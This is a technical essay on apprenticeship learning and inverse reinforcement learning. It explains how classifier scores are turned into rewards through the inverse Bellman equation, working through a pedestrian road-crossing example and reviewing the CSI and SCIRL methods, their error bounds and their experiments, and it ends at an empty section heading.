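# Extracting a reward from a learned score function, and checking it against the policy it produces

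## Background: learning from an expert when the reward is unknown

Apprenticeship learning is the problem of learning to perform a task by watching an expert, when nobody has written down what the expert is trying to achieve. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving to explain why it is needed. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays clear of the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and may slightly prefer the middle lane. A formula for all this would need a weight for each item. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not think they could specify these weights, and it is far easier to show someone how to drive.

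One family of methods for this problem starts with a classifier. An engineer trains it to predict the expert's next action, treats its scores as estimates of each action's long-term value, derives a reward from those scores, and trains a new policy on that reward. The policy should then collect about as much reward as the scores predicted. This agreement is easy to measure, but judging how far to trust it requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and an understanding of how little the classifier's training constrains its scores.

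### States, actions and long-run values

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that act to collect reward. Its standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, which Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2016), in *Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data*, define by its states, actions, reward function, transition probabilities and discount factor. A state s is a situation the agent may be in, and an action a is something it may do there. The transition probability P(s'|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s', and it depends only on the present state and action. The reward r(s,a) measures the immediate benefit of taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay.

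In a small example, a pedestrian stands at kerb A, waiting to cross a road. "Go" leads to the middle of the road, B, and "wait" leaves the pedestrian at A. From B, "go" reaches the far side and ends the episode, while "wait" leaves the pedestrian at B. Moves always succeed, the discount is γ = 0.9, and the end state has value 0 because nothing more happens there.

The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

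r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received two steps from now counts for 0.81. A policy π gives either a fixed action or a set of action probabilities for each state. Its value V^π(s) is the expected return from following π from state s onwards. The Q-function Q^π(s,a), also called the action-value function, is the expected return from taking action a in s and following π from then on.

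Write Q*(s,a) for the best return that any policy can achieve after taking a in s. It obeys the Bellman optimality equation,

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ max over a' of Q*(s',a') ],

where E averages over the possible next states s'. The intuition, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put it, is that an agent which already knew the optimal values one step ahead would only have to pick the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. A policy that always takes the highest-valued action is greedy, and a policy that is greedy with respect to Q* is optimal.

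Suppose the reward for crossing the road were known to be 1 for stepping from B to the far side and 0 for everything else. Then Q*(B,go) = 1. Waiting at B earns nothing and delays the same reward by one step, so Q*(B,wait) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Going from A also earns nothing and leads to B, where the best available value is 1, so Q*(A,go) = 0.9, and Q*(A,wait) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The greedy policy therefore chooses to go at both A and B. In this example, we use a known reward to calculate the values, then use the values to determine behaviour.

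An apprentice has to start from the pedestrian's behavior because it has no reward to put into the equation. It sees the pedestrian go from both A and B, and it may know how the road works or be able to sample it.

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning treats each recorded state and action as a training example and fits a function from states to actions, without modelling the purpose of the actions. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an expert provides routes through a city, and behaviour cloning might learn to turn right at a particular intersection. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same routes and looks for a reward function under which a good planner would have chosen them. Producing behaviour from that reward still requires solving a reinforcement learning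 problem. Many different rewards can also explain the same demonstrations. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's.

Apprenticeship learning is the wider goal, and either route may lead to it. Abbeel and Ng judge an apprentice by how well its policy does under the expert's own reward, which the apprentice never sees. Their algorithm guesses at rewards along the way, but its guarantee covers only the final policy. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as having just hit another car or driving in the middle lane. A policy whose discounted feature totals nearly match the expert's then earns nearly the same return whatever the weights are, even if the guessed reward is wrong. (Usage varies. Some authors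 reserve "apprenticeship learning" for methods that learn the policy directly, and set it against inverse reinforcement learning.)

The usual reason to recover a reward, even when a good copy of the policy is available, is that the reward transfers better to new conditions. Abbeel and Ng call it the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. Arora and Doshi add that even a slight change in the environment, such as in how noisy the transitions are, can make a learned policy useless, whereas a planner can use the same reward to compute a new policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives much the same motivation, that the learner often has to work under different dynamics from the expert's or under extra constraints.

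In 2013 Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Learning from Demonstrations*, put the claim to a test, and their theory came out against the reward. Let ε be the classification error, the share of cases in which the classifier's action differs from the expert's. If the training states follow the expert's own long-run distribution, the copied policy falls short of the expert by at most

2 ‖R‖ ε / (1 − γ)²,

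where ‖R‖ is the largest absolute reward. The comparable bound for an inverse method has an additional error term and a less favourable constant, which led Piot and colleagues to conclude that on paper estimating a reward only adds errors. I would not lean on this much if the discount is close to 1. At γ = 0.99 and an error of one per cent, the formula gives 200 ‖R‖, which is already the largest difference any two policies could have. The two bounds also measure different things, since the one for the inverse method refers to the learned reward and the one for copying to any reward at all.

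In their experiments, they generated 100 random decision problems with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions each, and gave every method a single expert trajectory of between 50 and 500 steps. When they drew a separate random reward for every state and action, the plain classifier overtook both inverse methods as the amount of data grew. When they put rewards on at most one in fifty state-action pairs, the inverse methods improved and the classifier did slightly worse. When the reward depended on the state alone, the inverse methods did better than the classifier. Their explanation is that planning ahead matters less when rewards are everywhere, so a wrong action does little harm. When rewards are few or depend only on the state, one wrong action can put the agent on a bad path.

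They then made 50 altered versions of each problem by changing the transition probabilities while keeping the set of states each action could reach. With sparse or state-only rewards and enough data, the inverse methods beat even a perfect copy of the original expert, whose policy was out of date under the new probabilities. With the dense random reward, copying the expert still worked better. The inverse methods had a large advantage throughout, because an exact planner with full knowledge of the dynamics turned their rewards into policies. The experiment therefore measures how useful the rewards were, but not how hard it is to train a policy on them.

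*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows exactly when a copy of the expert's policy is enough and when the reward itself matters. It assumes an expert who chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the action values. As long as the transitions and the discount stay fixed, every reward that explains the expert's behaviour under this model gives the same difference in value between any two policies. The logarithm of the copied policy's probabilities is one such reward, so a copy is enough for comparing policies. The choice among the many fitting rewards matters once someone changes the dynamics or the discount, or wants to interpret the reward. This is a problem for the approach, because those are also the cases where having a reward is most useful.

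### From a classifier to a score function

A classifier that chooses among a few actions usually computes a score for each one and predicts the action with the highest score. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, Klein, Geist and colleagues noticed how closely this matches reinforcement learning. The classifier's input is a state and its label is an action. Picking the highest-scoring action is a greedy policy, and the score corresponds to the action value. The abstract of *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* describes the classifier's rule as "curiously reminiscent" of reinforcement learning's Q-function and greedy policy.

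Call the number for action a in state s the score q(s,a), and the function that produces these numbers the score function. Suppose that training on the pedestrian's behaviour has produced these scores:

| State | go | wait | Top score m(s) | Score gap of "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (kerb) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B (middle) | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The top score m(s) is the largest score in a state, and the score gap of an action is m(s) − q(s,a). The greedy policy chooses "go" at both A and B, as the pedestrian did. The invented reward above led to the same policy, although its values for "go" and "wait" at A, 0.9 and 0.81, have little in common with the scores here.

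So far, the scores resemble action values only in form. The classifier learned to tell the expert's action from the others, and its training used no future rewards. But we can still read q as a Q-function. Piot and colleagues point out that every function of states and actions is the optimal Q-function of some reward, which we can find by solving the Bellman equation for r. The method therefore returns a reward whatever scores the classifier produces, which is a reason to look closely at where the scores come from.

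### What the classification losses settle

Training adjusts the scores to make a loss small, where the loss is a measure of how badly they fit the expert's recorded choices. Two losses are common. Write a_E for the action the expert took in state s. The large-margin loss for that example is

max over a of [ q(s,a) + ℓ(a_E,a) ] − q(s,a_E),

where the margin ℓ(a_E,a) is 0 if a is the expert's action and, in the version that Piot and colleagues use, 1 otherwise. The loss is zero when the expert's action outscores every other action by at least 1. At A the larger of 2 and 1 + 1 is 2, and subtracting q(A,go) = 2 leaves 0. At B the larger of 3 and 1.5 + 1 is 3, and the loss is again 0.

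The cross-entropy loss first turns scores into probabilities by the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(q(s,a)). It then takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the expert's action:

−q(s,a_E) + log of the sum over a of exp(q(s,a)).

At A, the softmax probability of "go" is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

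Some changes to the two scores at A, where the pedestrian goes, show what each loss can detect:

| Scores at A (go, wait) | Large-margin loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 12, 11 (10 added to both) | 0 | 0.31 |
| 4, 2 (both doubled) | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1, 0.5 (both halved) | 0.5 | 0.47 |

Adding the same number to both scores in a state changes neither loss, because both formulas compare actions only with other actions in the same state. This number, called a state offset and written b(s), can differ from state to state. For example, adding 10 to both scores at A and subtracting 50 from both at B would leave the fit and every predicted action unchanged, but it would change the reward computed from the scores. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a constant shift is the only transformation that leaves softmax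 probabilities unchanged.

Offsets also cause trouble in practice. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) used the large-margin loss to pretrain a network that would later learn from the real score in Atari games. They warn that with this loss alone there would be "nothing constraining the values between consecutive states", so they add losses that tie each state to the next through the observed rewards. An apprentice observes no rewards, so it can't use these added losses. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same problem in language models, whose raw output scores can differ from the values reached by further training by a considerable state-dependent offset.

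The losses differ in how they constrain the scale of the scores. The large-margin loss sets a minimum gap but no maximum. Once every gap is at least 1, doubling all the scores leaves the loss unchanged, and so does increasing the gap at B to 40 while the gap at A stays at 1. The loss therefore doesn't determine even the relative sizes of the gaps, although a reader who treats q as a Q-function will interpret those sizes as how much worse it is to wait.

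Cross-entropy does better if the expert is inconsistent. If the pedestrian went from A on 73 per cent of occasions and waited on the rest, the loss would be smallest at a gap of about 1. If the pedestrian always goes, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) treats this case for linear classifiers. If some classifier can get every training example right, cross-entropy approaches zero only as the size of the weights grows without limit. Under gradient descent, the direction of the weights converges to that of the separator with the widest margin, but the size of the scores depends on when training stopped. De Brébisson and Vincent (2016), in *The Z-loss*, observe more generally that shifting and scaling the scores leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, while scaling them changes the cross-entropy.

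Engineers can stop the scores from growing by penalising their squared size. If every state and action has its own free score, this penalty also determines an offset. A weak penalty combined with the large-margin loss would give 0.5 for "go" and −0.5 for "wait" at A. Piot and colleagues describe another method, which uses recorded transitions without rewards and penalises the size of the reward that the scores imply, linking the scores of neighbouring states. But the pedestrian's choices would have been the same under many other offsets, so in both cases the offset comes from the engineer's preference for certain scores or rewards. That preference may be reasonable, but the demonstrations cannot confirm it.

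### An early example: Freeway

The idea of treating a deep network's classification scores as action values goes back at least to a short workshop paper, *Deep Apprenticeship Learning for Playing Video Games* (Bogdanovic, Markovikj and colleagues, 2015). Bogdanovic and colleagues adapted the design of Mnih and colleagues, whose network learned from the game score to estimate a Q-value for each action from raw Atari frames. They removed the game score and trained a convolutional network to predict a human player's button presses.

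They used the game Freeway, in which the player crosses a road full of cars and earns a reward only for reaching the other side. They collected 500,000 examples of human play, each consisting of one, two or four frames and the action taken. They converted the frames to greyscale, shrank them to 83 by 83 pixels and subtracted the background. They held out one episode, about 2 per cent of the data, for testing, and trained for 24 hours. The number of frames made no significant difference.

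| Player | Freeway score |
|---|---|
| Random play | 0 |
| Sarsa | 11 |
| Network trained on human play | 17 |
| Human | 32 |

The imitation network beat Sarsa, a reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike the network, had access to the game score. This is impressive, and the likely reason, as the paper argues, is that rewards in Freeway are so rare that learning from them is very hard, while every frame of human play has a label. The network still reached only a little over half the human score, and the comparison covers one game with one number per player. Bogdanovic and colleagues saw the network stop for an approaching car, wait and move on. Maps of the pixels that most affected its chosen output highlighted nearby dangerous cars but not distant ones.

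The network diagram labels the outputs Q(s,a₁), Q(s,a₂) and Q(s,a₃), but the paper uses the network only as a classifier. It extracts no reward from the outputs and does not test whether they behave like long-run values. A good game score does not show that they do, because the score depends only on which output is largest. Training time was also fixed, and with a cross-entropy loss and a player as consistent as the pedestrian, another 24 hours of training could have enlarged the outputs while leaving the play much the same.

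### From scores to a checked policy

In *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) trained a classifier to obtain a score function, then fitted a reward to that function by regression. Unlike many inverse methods, theirs does not require solving a decision problem repeatedly.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow the same order in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. They begin with a diffusion policy, a model that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. They recover a Q-function from it, then separately estimate a state offset, which a policy does not contain, and finally compute the reward. On four sets of simulated control tasks, including robot manipulation, they report training two to three times faster than the fastest alternatives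 in most settings, with rewards of equal or better quality.

With a check at the end, the whole procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the expert's states and actions, and keep the full score function q(s,a) as well as the predicted action.
2. Compute a reward from the scores by solving the Bellman optimality equation for r, with q in the place of Q*.
3. Train a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning, as if it were the real one.
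4. Run the policy, add up the discounted reward it collects, and compare the total with the score of its first state and action. A pedestrian who sets out from A with "go" should collect a return of 2.

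## Computing a reward from the scores

The earlier calculation for the road crossing began with a reward and ended with action values. An apprentice with a trained classifier has to go the other way: it has scores that look like action values and needs a reward to match them. Put q in the place of Q* in the Bellman optimality equation, move the discounted term to the other side, and the result is

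r(s,a) = q(s,a) − γ E[ m(s') ],

where m(s') is the top score in the next state. This is the inverse Bellman equation, and r is the extracted reward. (The abstract of *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* has "reversed Bellman equation" for the same thing.) If a score stands for everything an action will bring, now and later, then the discounted top score of the next state stands for the later part. The difference is what the action earns on the spot.

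This direction is also much easier to compute. Q* appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, so finding it usually takes repeated passes over the states. The reward appears only once, and one subtraction per state and action is enough. For the pedestrian, with γ = 0.9:

| State and action | Score | Top score of next state | Extracted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, go | 2 | 3 | 2 − 2.7 = −0.7 |
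| A, wait | 1 | 2 | 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 |
| B, go | 3 | 0 (end) | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| B, wait | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 − 2.7 = −1.2 |

The difference between −0.8 and −1.2 in the table comes from score gaps that the pedestrian's behaviour did not determine. The table still looks like a sensible description of crossing a road, with a reward of 3 for reaching the far side, small negative rewards for everything else, and a lower reward for standing in the traffic than for standing at the kerb.

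### Why the scores are optimal for this reward

Every score function is the optimal Q-function of the reward extracted from it. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a short proof of this on the way to showing that a tiny change in a reward can change the best policy when two actions tie.

The first step of the proof is to check that q solves the Bellman optimality equation for r. The right-hand side of that equation is r(s,a) + γ E[m(s')], which equals q(s,a) by the definition of r. The second step is to show that no other bounded function solves the equation. Suppose two bounded functions solve it, and the largest difference between them is d. Their best values in any state then differ by at most d. The right-hand side multiplies the expected best value by γ, so the two right-hand sides differ by at most γd. Each function equals its own right-hand side, so d is at most γd. Since γ is below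 1, d must be 0.

The pedestrian's numbers confirm it. Value iteration, a standard way of solving the Bellman equation, starts with a value of 0 for every action and repeatedly replaces each value with the reward plus the discounted best value of the next state. Given only the four extracted rewards, it produces:

| Pass | A, go | A, wait | B, go | B, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | 3 | −1.2 |
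| 2 | 2 | −1.43 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

After three passes the values are the classifier's scores, and further passes change nothing.

The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so the optimality of q is not evidence that the classifier has learned what the expert wants. Training does affect whether the expert's action scores highest. If the expert's action scores highest in every state, the expert's policy is optimal under the extracted reward.

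For a given score function and transitions, the equation allows only one reward of the form r(s,a). If the reward may also depend on the next state, several rewards can satisfy it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the optimal Q-function determines such a reward's average over the possible next states, but not how the reward is spread over them.

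Errors can grow much more when going from the reward to the action values than when extracting the reward from the scores. Xu shows that changing the scores by at most ε changes the extracted reward by at most (1 + γ)ε, which is less than double. But changing the reward by at most δ can change the optimal action values by as much as δ/(1 − γ), or ten times δ at γ = 0.9. In the road example the smallest score gap is 1, so the best action can't change if every action value moves by less than 0.5. At γ = 0.9, a reward error below 0.05 everywhere guarantees this. For the same gap at γ = 0.99, the error would have to stay below 0.005. An exact calculation can meet either limit, but in most tasks the reward is an estimate.

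### Cascaded Supervised IRL

The table above required knowing where each action leads, and an apprentice usually has only a record of what happened. Cascaded Supervised IRL, or CSI, is the method that Klein and colleagues designed for this situation. Klein (2013), in *Contributions à l’apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, a doctoral thesis, sets it out in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the expert's states and actions, and keep its score function q.
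2. Take a second set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s'. For each one, compute r̂ = q(s,a) − γ m(s').
3. Fit a regressor, a model that predicts a number, to these values of r̂ from the state and action. The fitted function R̂(s,a) is the reward.

The second set needs neither rewards nor an expert. Someone can collect it by acting at random, which has the advantage of including actions the expert avoids. Almost any classifier has a score function and any regression method works, so an engineer can choose both to suit the task.

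The regression is needed because each r̂ uses a single sampled next state, while the inverse Bellman equation uses an average over next states. Suppose that on one attempt in five the traffic held the pedestrian at the kerb after "go". Transitions from A would then give r̂ = 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7 when the pedestrian reached B, and r̂ = 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 when the pedestrian did not. The extracted reward is the average of the two weighted by their probabilities, 0.8 × (−0.7) + 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.52. These probabilities need not be known, because the function with the smallest mean squared error is this average, and a least-squares fit approaches it as data accumulate. In a large task most state-action pairs occur once or never, so the regressor also has to estimate their rewards from similar pairs.

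If moves always succeed and the record includes all four state-action pairs, as it could for the pedestrian, every r̂ is already exact, so the regressor only has to store the table.

An engineer with a simulator can skip the third step unless the reward has to transfer to a changed environment. The simulator provides each next state, so a program can compute r̂ on every new transition and use it directly as the reward. This reward is noisier than r(s,a), but it has the same average over next states and therefore the same optimal action values, and it avoids the regressor's errors. If the environment changes and the program keeps computing r̂ from the new transitions, the average of r̂ becomes the inverse Bellman reward for the new environment. The optimal Q-function is then q again, so the best policy is still the classifier's own, however unsuitable it has become. A function R̂(s,a) fitted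 in the old environment and then frozen can lead to a different policy in the new one.

Later work follows the same steps in the same order for an expert who chooses partly at random, but replaces the top score in the equation with a smoothed version. Chen and colleagues compute the corresponding difference on each transition and train a reward network on it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* derives error bounds that separate errors in the estimated policy from errors in the estimated action values. In *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin instead use the equation while training the classifier, through the penalty on implied rewards described earlier.

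### When only the expert's data exist

Often there is no second set of transitions. The pedestrian's record contains "go" from A to B (r̂ = −0.7) and "go" from B to the far side (r̂ = 3), but no example of waiting. A regressor trained on this record may assign waiting any value, including one higher than the reward for going.

Klein fills the gap with a rule. For every recorded state, and every action that the expert did not take there, add a made-up training example with the reward

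min r̂ − 1,

where the minimum runs over all the expert's transitions. Klein points out that many inverse methods make a similar assumption, that the expert's choice beats the alternatives by some margin. In the road example the minimum is −0.7, so both waits get −1.7 instead of the −0.8 and −1.2 from the inverse Bellman equation.

With these rewards, going is still the best action at both A and B, and its optimal values are still 2 and 3. But the value of waiting falls from 1 to 0.1 at A and from 1.5 to 1 at B. The classifier's scores are no longer the optimal Q-function of the reward, although they still agree with it on every action the expert took.

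The error bound for CSI does not apply to this version, as Klein acknowledges. The theorem concerns a regressor that estimates q(s,a) − γ E[m(s')], and the made-up examples are not samples of that quantity. The rule can also fail outright. Adding 10 to both of the classifier's scores at A leaves either of the usual losses unchanged, but the expert's transitions now give r̂ = 12 − 2.7 = 9.3 at A and r̂ = 3 at B, so the rule assigns a reward of 2 to each wait. A pedestrian who waits at B forever collects 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = 20, while going brings 3 and ends the episode, so the best policy under this reward is to walk into the middle of the road and stay there.

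The full inverse Bellman equation avoids this problem. It still gives a reward of −1.2 for waiting at B, and going remains optimal in both places. The rule fails because "one less than the expert's worst reward" can still be positive, and in a task that ends, an agent can then collect reward indefinitely by never finishing. The sign is therefore worth checking when using the rule in such a task. A negative value prevents this, but the rule still ignores where the untried action leads.

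### How large the error can be

For the version with a second set of transitions, Klein gives a bound and credits the proof to Bilal Piot. It limits how far the expert's policy falls short of the best possible policy when the learned reward R̂ is the measure. On average over the states that the expert visits in the long run, the shortfall is at most

1/(1 − γ) × [ ε_C Δq + ε_R (1 + C) ].

Here ε_C is again the classification error, measured on the expert's states, and Δq is the largest score gap in any state. The regression error ε_R is the difference between the fitted reward R̂ and the exact extracted reward r, measured in each state at the action where they differ most and averaged over the expert's states. It therefore includes errors on actions the expert never chose.

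The concentration coefficient C compares the states that the expert visits with those visited by the best policy for R̂, when that policy starts from the expert's long-run distribution. C is a discounted average, over the number of steps taken, of the largest ratio between a state's probability under this policy and its probability under the expert. It equals 1 if the two policies are the same, and it can be infinite if the new policy reaches a state the expert never visits. Since C depends on the best policy for R̂, nobody can calculate it before learning the reward.

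Under the exact extracted reward, the expert loses nothing on steps where it agrees with the classifier and at most Δq on the others. They disagree on a share ε_C of all steps, so the discounted losses add up to at most ε_C Δq/(1 − γ), which is one of the two terms. The other term comes from replacing r by R̂. This shifts the expert's value by at most ε_R/(1 − γ), and the value of the best policy for R̂ by up to C times as much, since that policy may often visit states the expert seldom visits.

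Now take the largest gap from the road example, 1.5, and suppose a classification error of one per cent and a regression error of 0.05:

| Discount γ | Bound with C = 1 | Bound with C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 3.15 |
| 0.99 | 11.5 | 31.5 |
| 0.999 | 115 | 315 |

The scores lie between 1 and 3. With the most favourable C, the guarantee is loose but informative at γ = 0.9, while at γ = 0.99 it allows a shortfall nearly four times the largest score. The table also understates how fast the bound can grow, because it holds the gap fixed. Klein notes that Δq can itself grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), in which case the classification term grows with the square of that factor. When C is 1, the regressor contributes 0.1 of the 0.115 inside the brackets, so a better classifier would hardly help here, but more transitions with untried actions in the expert's usual states might.

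If both errors are zero, the expert visits every state, and no other action ties for the top score, then the expert's policy is the only optimal one for R̂, which rules out a reward that is zero everywhere. But the bound gives no information about the expert's true reward, and a policy that does well under R̂ could still do badly under the true reward.

### SCIRL: putting the future into the classifier

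CSI trains its classifier without any regard for time and brings in the transitions afterwards. In an earlier method, SCIRL (Structured Classification for IRL), Klein and colleagues reverse this order. Like Abbeel and Ng, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ·φ(s). The long-run value of an action, if the expert takes over afterwards, is then the same weighted sum of the features' discounted future totals:

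Q(s,a) = θ·μ(s,a), where μ(s,a) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ],

starting from s₀ = s with action a and following the expert from then on. SCIRL estimates μ and gives it to the classifier as its input features. Training finds the weights θ that best separate the expert's actions from the rest, and these are also the weights of the reward. There is no equation to invert at the end.

The road crossing needs only one feature, equal to 1 for stepping from B to the far side and 0 for everything else. This feature depends on the action as well as the state, which the thesis allows. Its discounted future totals are 0.9 for going and 0.81 for waiting at A, and 1 and 0.9 at B. If the feature's weight is θ, the gap between going and waiting is 0.09θ at A and 0.1θ at B, so a large-margin classifier that requires a gap of at least 1 needs a weight of about 11.1. The learned reward is then 11.1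 for stepping from B to the far side and 0 for everything else. No weight could produce the scores 2, 1, 3 and 1.5, or add 10 to both scores at A. Fixing the features in advance removes the freedom that caused trouble for the expert-only rule, but that freedom returns as more features are added, and with a separate feature for every state and action, the scores could again be anything.

For expert-only data, SCIRL has its own rule, which assumes that a wrong action only delays the expert by one step, so μ for any untried action is γ times μ for the expert's action. Klein compares this to a driving-school car with dual controls, where a passenger nudges the wheel and the expert quickly corrects. The rule is exactly right for the pedestrian, because waiting is a one-step delay. It would be badly wrong for an action like stepping in front of a lorry, and Klein warns against using it where the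 expert can't recover from a single mistake.

The bound for SCIRL has the form

C_f/(1 − γ) × [ ε_Q + ε_C × 2γ‖R‖/(1 − γ) ].

Here ε_Q measures how much errors in the estimate of μ distort the scores, and ‖R‖ is again the largest absolute reward. C_f is a concentration coefficient for the worst possible sequence of policies, whereas CSI's bound uses a coefficient for only one policy. Piot and colleagues compare this bound with the one for plain copying. With a perfect estimate of μ and C_f = 1, it has the same form as the copying bound multiplied by γ, so it is just as uninformative when γ is close to 1.

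Klein and colleagues also consider the objection that a zero reward would satisfy the bound trivially. Weights of zero would give all actions the same score, so the classifier could only guess, which is the worst it can do. Training therefore makes a zero reward very unlikely.

### The mountain-car and highway tests

Since the theory does not apply to the expert-only rules, the evidence for them comes from experiments. Klein tested both methods on two small simulated problems, repeating each experiment 100 times. He compared the methods with Relative Entropy IRL, which also avoids repeatedly solving a decision problem but needs extra transitions from a non-expert policy. Because Klein had written the expert's reward, the tests could measure how well the final policies did under that reward, which the bounds do not establish.

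In the mountain-car problem, a car at the bottom of a valley is too weak to climb straight out and must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The expert always started far from the goal and moving away from it, and supplied 10, 30, 100 or 300 samples. The sets of 10 and 30 samples typically did not contain a complete trip. The expert's trips never included states in which the car is near the goal but rolling away from it. Tests started anywhere, including in those states, and counted the steps to the goal, up to 300. CSI used a support vector machine as its classifier and support vector regression with default settings. Relative Entropy received 1,000 additional random trajectories of five steps each.

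In the highway problem, a fast car must pass slower ones, with three lanes, a shoulder on each side and three speeds. The expert's reward was 1 for driving at top speed, −1 for a collision and −0.5 for leaving the road. The problem has 3,645 state-action pairs, and the expert supplied between 9 and 400 samples. Relative Entropy also used 100 random walks of ten steps each.

CSI and SCIRL both did better than Relative Entropy on the mountain car, without its extra data for finding the reward. In an earlier round with the same set-up, SCIRL had also beaten a plain classifier from 30 samples on, and came close to the expert once the data included a full trip. To separate CSI from SCIRL, Klein tested whether their average results were equal:

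| Mountain car: expert samples | p-value | Highway: expert samples | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 9 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.38 | 49 | 0.0089 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 100 | 0.0018 |
| 300 | 0.74 | 225 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| | | 400 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |

A small p-value means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the two methods were equally good. With a threshold of 0.01, CSI was better on the mountain car only with 10 samples, and on the highway with 49 or more. The last p-value is so small mostly because there were 100 repetitions with little variation between them. On the highway, all three inverse methods performed so similarly that Klein had to enlarge part of the graph to tell them apart. Overall, CSI is slightly better than SCIRL on one problem and about equal on the other.

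Klein attributes the advantage over plain classification to the reward, which can guide an agent through states the expert never visited. That is plausible, but the inverse methods also used information that the classifier lacked. On the mountain car, the algorithm that turned the rewards into policies learned from the same 1,000 random trajectories that Relative Entropy used. On the highway, an exact planner with full knowledge of the dynamics computed the policies. CSI and SCIRL were therefore "expert-only" in how they found their rewards, but turning those rewards into policies required much more information.

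Klein acknowledges setting this last step aside, and had already seen it cause difficulties elsewhere. At a summer school in 2012, Klein and two colleagues tried SCIRL on a robot arm that a person steers through a brain-computer interface. The algorithm found a reward, but the group ran out of time to collect the data for training a policy on it, so they never learned whether the reward was any good.

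## Extraction when scores are log-probabilities

The inverse Bellman equation suits an expert who always takes the best action. Suppose instead that the pedestrian goes from A 73 per cent of the time and from B 82 per cent of the time, and otherwise waits. Under the reward extracted so far, every wait is a mistake, however often it happens. Another model of the expert uses these frequencies by assuming that the expert follows the softmax rule, choosing actions with probabilities proportional to exp(q(s,a)).

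This rule has two common justifications. Economists assume that people always take the action with the highest value, but that each action's value includes a random term the observer can't see, drawn afresh at every step from a Gumbel distribution. Machine-learning researchers more often assume that the expert values both the reward and the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), at every step. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that when the random terms average zero and the scales match, the two assumptions lead to the same values and the same action probabilities. Recorded behaviour is therefore not enough to distinguish them.

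Under either assumption, the value of being in a state is the soft value,

V(s) = log of the sum over a of exp(q(s,a)).

At A this is log(e² + e¹) ≈ 2.31, which is also the average score under the pedestrian's own probabilities (1.73) plus their entropy (0.58). At B it is about 3.20. Putting V in the place of the top score m gives the soft inverse Bellman equation,

r(s,a) = q(s,a) − γ E[ V(s') ].

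| State and action | Score | Probability | Soft value of next state | Extracted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, go | 2 | 0.73 | 3.20 | −0.88 |
| A, wait | 1 | 0.27 | 2.31 | −1.08 |
| B, go | 3 | 0.82 | 0 (end) | 3 |
| B, wait | 1.5 | 0.18 | 3.20 | −1.38 |

The three negative rewards are lower than their earlier values of −0.7, −0.8 and −1.2 because the soft value includes the entropy of later choices and the equation subtracts it. The earlier proof that q is the only solution still works, since it requires only that changing every score by at most d changes a state's value by at most d, and this is true of both V and m. An agent that maximises reward plus entropy under these four rewards will therefore go with probability 0.73 at A and 0.82 at B.

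Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives log π(a|s) = q(s,a) − V(s), so a method that starts with only the probabilities must find the state offset V(s) separately.

V is easy to compute when there are only a few actions. When actions are continuous, such as the movements of a robot arm, the sum becomes an integral. Chen and colleagues avoid the integral by regression, drawing actions from a reference distribution and fitting a number v by minimising the average of exp(z) − z − 1, where z = q(s,a) − v. At the minimum, the average of exp(q(s,a) − v) equals 1, so v is the logarithm of the average of exp(q), which is the continuous version of the soft value.

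### Extracting with one formula and optimising with another

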